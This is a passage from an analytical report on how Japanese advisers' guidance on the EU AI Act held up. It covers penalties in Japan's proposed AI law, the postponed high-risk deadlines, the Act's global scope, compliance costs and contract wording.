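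Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that the bill would set a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order, and would allow on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. These figures come from a small technology site and could change before the bill reaches parliament. If they are right, the EU's maximum fine for a large model provider, at least 15 million euros, is more than 20 times as high. A fine of 100 million yen would be small for OpenAI. The threat of prison might be a stronger deterrent, at least for managers who live in Japan.

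### How the advice has aged

Searches found no JRI publication on the EU AI Act from this period either, so only the other advisers' work can be compared with what happened. Advice on the Act was in plenty of demand. The University of Tokyo's webinar series reached its fifth event in July 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models began.

The deadlines were the part of the advice to firms that became most outdated. In a newsletter of 17 November 2025, 石川 gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but also covered the moves to amend the Act. The Commission published its proposal two days later. The Asahi Kasei article of January 2026 wrongly stated in a heading that the EU had postponed the rules, when the Commission had only proposed doing so. It also listed medical devices among the systems whose rules would be delayed from August 2026 to December 2027, although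 the rules for AI in such products had a separate, later timetable. In March, *AI 基本法とソフトローで日本の AI 活用は進むか* (重原 2026), a report from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, still gave August 2026 as the date when the Act would apply in full, which was closer to the law as it then stood. The safest advice that spring would have been to give both the existing and the proposed dates, labelled as such.

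The advice on who falls under the Act has held up much better. 重原 told Japanese companies connected with the EU market that the rules covered them and that fines would depend on worldwide sales. Both points remain true, and Cooley says the Act still applies globally after the Omnibus to those who place AI on the EU market. The earlier advice to list AI systems and work out the company's role for each does not depend on the deadlines.

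The contrast between European hard law and Japanese soft law is now only partly accurate. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* called Japan's position "consistent and stable", but the November drafts have made that description out of date for the most capable models. One Asia judged the direction better in August 2026, when it called the existing system a waypoint rather than a destination. The contrast still holds for ordinary companies. An Osaka firm selling applicant-ranking software in France will have to meet all the high-risk duties from December 2027, while in Japan even the amended Act would probably impose no new duties on it. 重原 expected the practical detail of Japan's approach to come from discussions within each industry, and that is still the place for most companies to look.

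By a rough calculation, preparing early was mostly not a waste. The Commission's old estimate put compliance and verification for an average high-risk system at no more than 14,500 euros. If the Osaka firm spent that in summer 2026, 16 months too soon, and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on the money, it lost less than 1,000 euros. The bigger risk is that the final standards differ from the firm's guesses and it has to repeat the verification, which could be about half of the cost. So a company can sensibly put off the formal assessment until the standards are clearer, but it has little reason to put off its inventory, data checks or logging.

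Contracts need more attention. The Munich office may have negotiated a right to leave its American vendor if the vendor did not complete a conformity assessment by "2 August 2026", but the law no longer requires the assessment by that date. A clause tied to "the date on which the high-risk rules apply" would have adjusted automatically.

In *企業の AI 導入・利用に必要な人権の視点* (2026), 中, an analyst at the Daiwa Institute of Research, gave a reason to prepare that does not depend on when the rules take effect. The report starts from the people a company's AI can harm, such as job applicants and consumers, and treats the spread of regulation as a response to that danger. The EU has delayed the rules for hiring software by 16 months, but the delay does not help an applicant whom the software rejects in Munich. EU data-protection law already restricts important decisions made entirely by machine, so if the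 Munich office lets the program reject people with no human review, it may be breaking the law today.
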